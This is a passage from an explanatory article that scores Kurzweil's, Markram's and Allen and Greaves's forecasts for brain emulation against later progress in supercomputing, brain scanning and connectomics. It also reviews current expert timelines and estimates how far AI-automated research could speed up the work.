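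Vague wording also affects Kurzweil's overall record. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he scored 108 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, which is a success rate of 94 per cent. *Kurzweil's predictions* graded ten independently and found that he had read nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Some predictions were also very safe. One from 1999, which Rad Geek People's Daily reproduces, was that by 2009 researchers would have begun to reverse-engineer the brain by scanning both dead brains and living ones. This was correct, but it predicted only that the work would begin, not how fast it would progress.

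Kurzweil's date for uploading may have slipped. In 2019, when asked how far off it was to collect everything in a person's brain, he said that this requires going inside the brain, which would be possible in the 2030s, according to COSM's *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil*. In his 2024 book, he expects nanobots to copy the data in a living brain in the early 2040s, according to the notes in Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. His 2019 answer may have described an earlier stage, however. He kept 2045 as the date of the singularity in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), and Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* finds that his expectations have changed little in 20 years.

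### The hardware forecasts

Kurzweil estimated in the Tom Peters interview that simulating all the brain's regions would take 10^14 to 10^16 calculations a second. His date of 2010 for supercomputers to reach this speed was about right, since the fastest passed 10^15 in 2008 and 10^16 in 2011. He expected $1,000 to buy the same power by 2020. A $700 graphics card released that year performed about 3 × 10^13 standard calculations a second, roughly a third of his lowest figure.

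Sandberg and Bostrom were more cautious, concluding in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 (ion channels and voltages) is detailed enough, and that emulations of simple mammals could come one or two decades earlier. A Medley of Potpourri's *Mind uploading updated* (2018) reprints a chart comparing the computing needs of their emulation levels with each year's fastest supercomputer. The chart's trendline is based on capacity doubling every 1.1 years.

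That trend starts at 10^15 calculations a second in 2008 and reaches 10^18 in 2019, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought would be enough to simulate a human brain made of simple spiking neurons. Frontier was the first supercomputer in the standard ranking to reach 10^18, in 2022. By November 2024 the leading machine, El Capitan, had reached 1.7 × 10^18, while the trend implied about 3 × 10^19. The actual doubling time since 2008 was about 1.5 years. At that pace, supercomputers would reach 10^22, the roadmap's figure for level 5, in the early to mid-2040s. The hardware part of the forecast could therefore still come true, but emulating a human brain would also require a scan and recordings that nobody has begun to collect at that scale.

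### Markram's ten years

Markram's forecast is easier to score because he set a date, 2019, and a standard for success. He said that if the project succeeded, a hologram would give the talk at the conference. No simulated brain that could do this existed in 2019, and none exists now.

Markram's defenders could count his ten years from the date the project was funded. According to National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?*, the European Commission awarded the Human Brain Project its billion-euro grant on 23 January 2013, which would move the deadline to January 2023. The project did not build a human brain by then either. Fudan University's network of 86 billion model neurons dates from about the same time, but it came from another project and does not meet Markram's own standard.

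Markram had made that standard clear in a dispute with IBM. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, and the work won the Gordon Bell prize for high-performance computing. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reports that Markram wrote to IBM's chief technical officer, calling Modha's paper a "hoax" and accusing him of "mass deception". By that standard, simulating as many simplified cells as a brain has neurons does not reproduce the brain, whether it is a cat's or a person's.

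### Allen and Greaves's 2045

Allen and Greaves wrote that the singularity would be "a very long time coming", in a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*. According to AI Impacts's summary, they argued that human-level AI requires a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and that each of these was unlikely by 2045.

With 19 years left until 2045, the two parts of the forecast about brains look safer than the part about building AI from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought AI research was not improving exponentially and was unlikely to improve fast. It has since advanced much faster than they expected, without needing advances in neuroscience first. If AI brings about a singularity before 2045, their overall forecast will be wrong, but the complexity brake could still hold for the brain.

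### Twenty-one doublings

Kurzweil's claim about brain scanning is the best test of his general law in this field because he attached a rate to it. In a talk (Kurzweil, 2006), he said he could give a figure for the resolution of brain scanning in 2014 that was likely to be correct. In 2010 he repeated in The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring* that resolution was doubling each year.

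Doubling every year from 2005 to 2026 multiplies resolution by 2^21, or 2,097,152. How demanding that is depends on whether resolution refers to a voxel's width or its volume. Kurzweil's chart, *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning*, uses millimetres, which suggests width. The magazine article quoted in *Re: trends in brain imaging* gives resolution "per unit volume", which is a much easier target.

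| | If width halves every year | If volume halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected width in 2026, starting from 1 mm | 0.5 nanometres | 8 micrometres |
| Expected reduction in width | 2.1 million-fold | 128-fold |
| Reduction in width from 1 mm to 0.25 mm | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Doublings achieved, out of 21 | 2 | 6 |

The 0.25-millimetre voxels come from a whole-brain scan of a living person that Lüsebrink and colleagues published in 2017. In 2024 a French team published images from an unusually powerful 11.7-tesla scanner, with pixels 0.2 millimetres wide in slices a millimetre thick. Even a scanner that resolved 0.1 millimetres in every direction would have achieved only about three doublings by width or ten by volume.

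The comparison is generous to Kurzweil because it starts from an ordinary scan and ends with an exceptional one. In January 2001, another message in *Re: trends in brain imaging* put the best MRI of a human head at about 0.25 millimetres within a slice. Starting from that figure, there has been almost no progress. Ordinary scans have not changed much either. Future Timeline's *BigBrain* (2013) still gave 1 millimetre as typical for MRI.

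Physics explains why resolution improves so slowly. The strength of an MRI signal depends on how much tissue each voxel contains, and averaging repeated scans reduces the noise only gradually:

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ voxel volume × √(scanning time)

Halving the width of a voxel cuts its volume, and therefore its signal, to an eighth. To make up for that, the person would have to stay in the scanner 64 times as long. If a scan takes five minutes at 1 millimetre, it takes more than five hours at half a millimetre and two weeks at a quarter. Stronger magnets and better detectors have reduced these times, but halving the width every year would require a 64-fold improvement each year.

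The NESS made a general version of this objection in 2010, arguing that in some fields each small gain is much harder than the last, which cancels out the exponential improvement in tools. Its example was speech recognition, where accuracy seemed to have stalled. Neural networks have since made speech recognition far more accurate, so a stalled field can recover when a new method arrives, as Kurzweil's law predicts. There has been no comparable new method for scanning living human brains in 21 years.

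### Why dead tissue needs its own score

Kurzweil's defenders could point out that connectomics laboratories work with voxels of about 10 nanometres. If a chart compared a 2005 MRI scan at 1 millimetre with a 2024 electron-microscope map at 10 nanometres, resolution would seem to have improved 100,000-fold in 19 years, or doubled every 14 months, which is almost exactly the rate he predicted.

A chart that moved from scans of living people to images of dead tissue would show a false trend in resolution, because the apparent improvement would only reflect the switch. Electron microscopes could already resolve synapses when biologists mapped the worm's nervous system in 1986. Resolution in preserved tissue has hardly improved since 2005 and did not need to. Progress there has come from better automation.

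Large samples still require lower resolution. The BigBrain atlas of 2013 covers an entire human brain, which researchers cut into thousands of thin slices and scanned at a resolution of 20 micrometres. That is 50 times finer than ordinary MRI but coarser than the width of a red blood cell, which is 8 micrometres. Each voxel contains 8 billion times as much tissue as a voxel 10 nanometres on a side.

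Scans of dead tissue can map a brain's wiring, but Kurzweil's forecast requires scanning a living brain, which nanobots are supposed to copy while its owner is using it. In the 2005 Tom Peters interview, he said scanners could already see individual connections between neurons signalling in real time. Microscopes could then do this in small, exposed patches of animal brain, but no scanner can yet do it throughout a living person's brain.

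### What forecasters expect now

The summary sheet of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that the ability to acquire data about brains has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. This is much slower than Kurzweil's yearly doubling, which would mean a thousandfold increase per decade. Over 21 years, the estimated rate gives an increase of about 30 times, compared with two million times at Kurzweil's rate.

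The 2025 report's forecasts are nevertheless optimistic about small animals. It forecasts that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, small fish and bees, could arrive "within the decade" for low hundreds of millions of dollars. "Within the decade" could mean by 2030 or within ten years. In May 2026, the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly in three to eight years, or between 2029 and 2034. This estimate is not independent of the 2025 report, which one of the institute's investigators co-wrote.

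Both forecasts assume that someone pays for a coordinated project. They also assume that a small brain is simple enough for laboratories to measure its wiring, activity and chemistry together, which nobody has yet done. Whether they come true will depend partly on what counts as an emulation. By a loose standard, the virtual fly of March 2026 could already qualify.

The forecast of about $1 per neuron by 2030 is less ambiguous, but meeting it would require costs to fall seven times as fast as they have on average. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.16 per human neuron. Reaching $1 per neuron in a fish or a fly would not mean reaching it in a mammal, whose neurons take more work to trace.

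The Allen Institute says emulation of the human brain is "likely a few decades away". It would take something like an entire data centre, unprecedented funding, and a way to infer what many neurons do from their wiring and molecules, because scientists could not record the activity of them all.

Neuroscientists outside the field expect even later dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for a study published in 2025. The respondents' median dates for successful emulation were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. The worm date is at least ten years later than the Allen Institute's range for the fly, whose brain is much larger. Specialists know the new techniques better, but they also have more reason to be optimistic because they are seeking funding to use them. A convincing worm or fly emulation by 2034 would show that the outsiders were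 too pessimistic.

### If AI automates the research

The dates in these forecasts could be too late if AI takes over much of the scientific work. AI would help most with tasks that laboratories already do on computers.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tissue | Finding better recipes, controlling robots | Chemical reactions, staining, cutting |
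| Imaging | Designing microscopes, compressing images | Building microscopes and scanning the tissue |
| Tracing neurons | Almost all of it | Checking a sample by hand |
| Recording living animals | Choosing experiments, analysing results | Raising animals and observing their behaviour |
| Building the model | Coding, fitting parameters | Running the simulations |
| Testing the model | Designing tests | New experiments on living animals |

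Wellcome's plan for a mouse connectome shows how much difference this could make. It takes up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging on 20 microscopes. If AI did everything after the imaging instantly, the project would still take five years. In general, if AI multiplies the speed of a share p of the work by s, the remaining time is

new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is 12/17, so even an infinitely fast AI could make the project only 3.4 times as fast. To go faster, the laboratory would have to buy more microscopes. With 100 microscopes, imaging would take one year. AI would reduce the cost more than the time, because proofreading makes up most of the cost.

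AI would help less with finding out how neurons behave, because that depends on experiments. An AI system could choose more informative experiments, so researchers would need fewer. But to check whether a model learns as a mouse does over a month, researchers have to observe a mouse for a month.

A memo posted online in 2026 estimates the shortest possible schedule for human emulation. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work, within 20 years and probably within five to ten, and thinks human emulation is unlikely to come first. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, the author estimates that the remaining work would take about six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more realistically over a year. The six-month schedule would require around $10 billion of equipment and success on the first attempt.

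Most of that time goes on physical work. Technicians would have to cut a human brain into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks, each needing four or five days of treatment and imaging. Scanning them all within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff. Researchers would also have to learn how synapses change over hours and days, perhaps by growing neurons in dishes, where they take one to three months to mature. A million of these measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but the author does not know how many an emulation needs.

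The figure of 16,000 microscopes assumes a microscope with the detail of LICONN and the speed of light-sheet microscopes that do not yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron. The memo's figure is 900,000 at the speed LICONN has achieved. The memo also assumes that AI could solve the remaining problems of staining and modelling within months, so its schedule is closer to a lower limit on the time needed than to a forecast.

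The author thinks early spending would hardly change that schedule. If AGI were five years away, everything the field achieved before then would save about one month afterwards, because AI would quickly redo most of the intellectual work. This estimate is a guess, and it may undervalue trained technicians, working microscopes and years of recordings from living animals, which would be hardest for AI to replace quickly.

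The readers who replied did little to test these numbers. One agreed that emulation was a poor investment for reducing the risks of AGI, but recommended that the author explain at the top of the memo how AI had helped write it. The author then added a note that the ideas were the author's own and that an AI model had written most of the appendices, which contain the detailed cost estimates.
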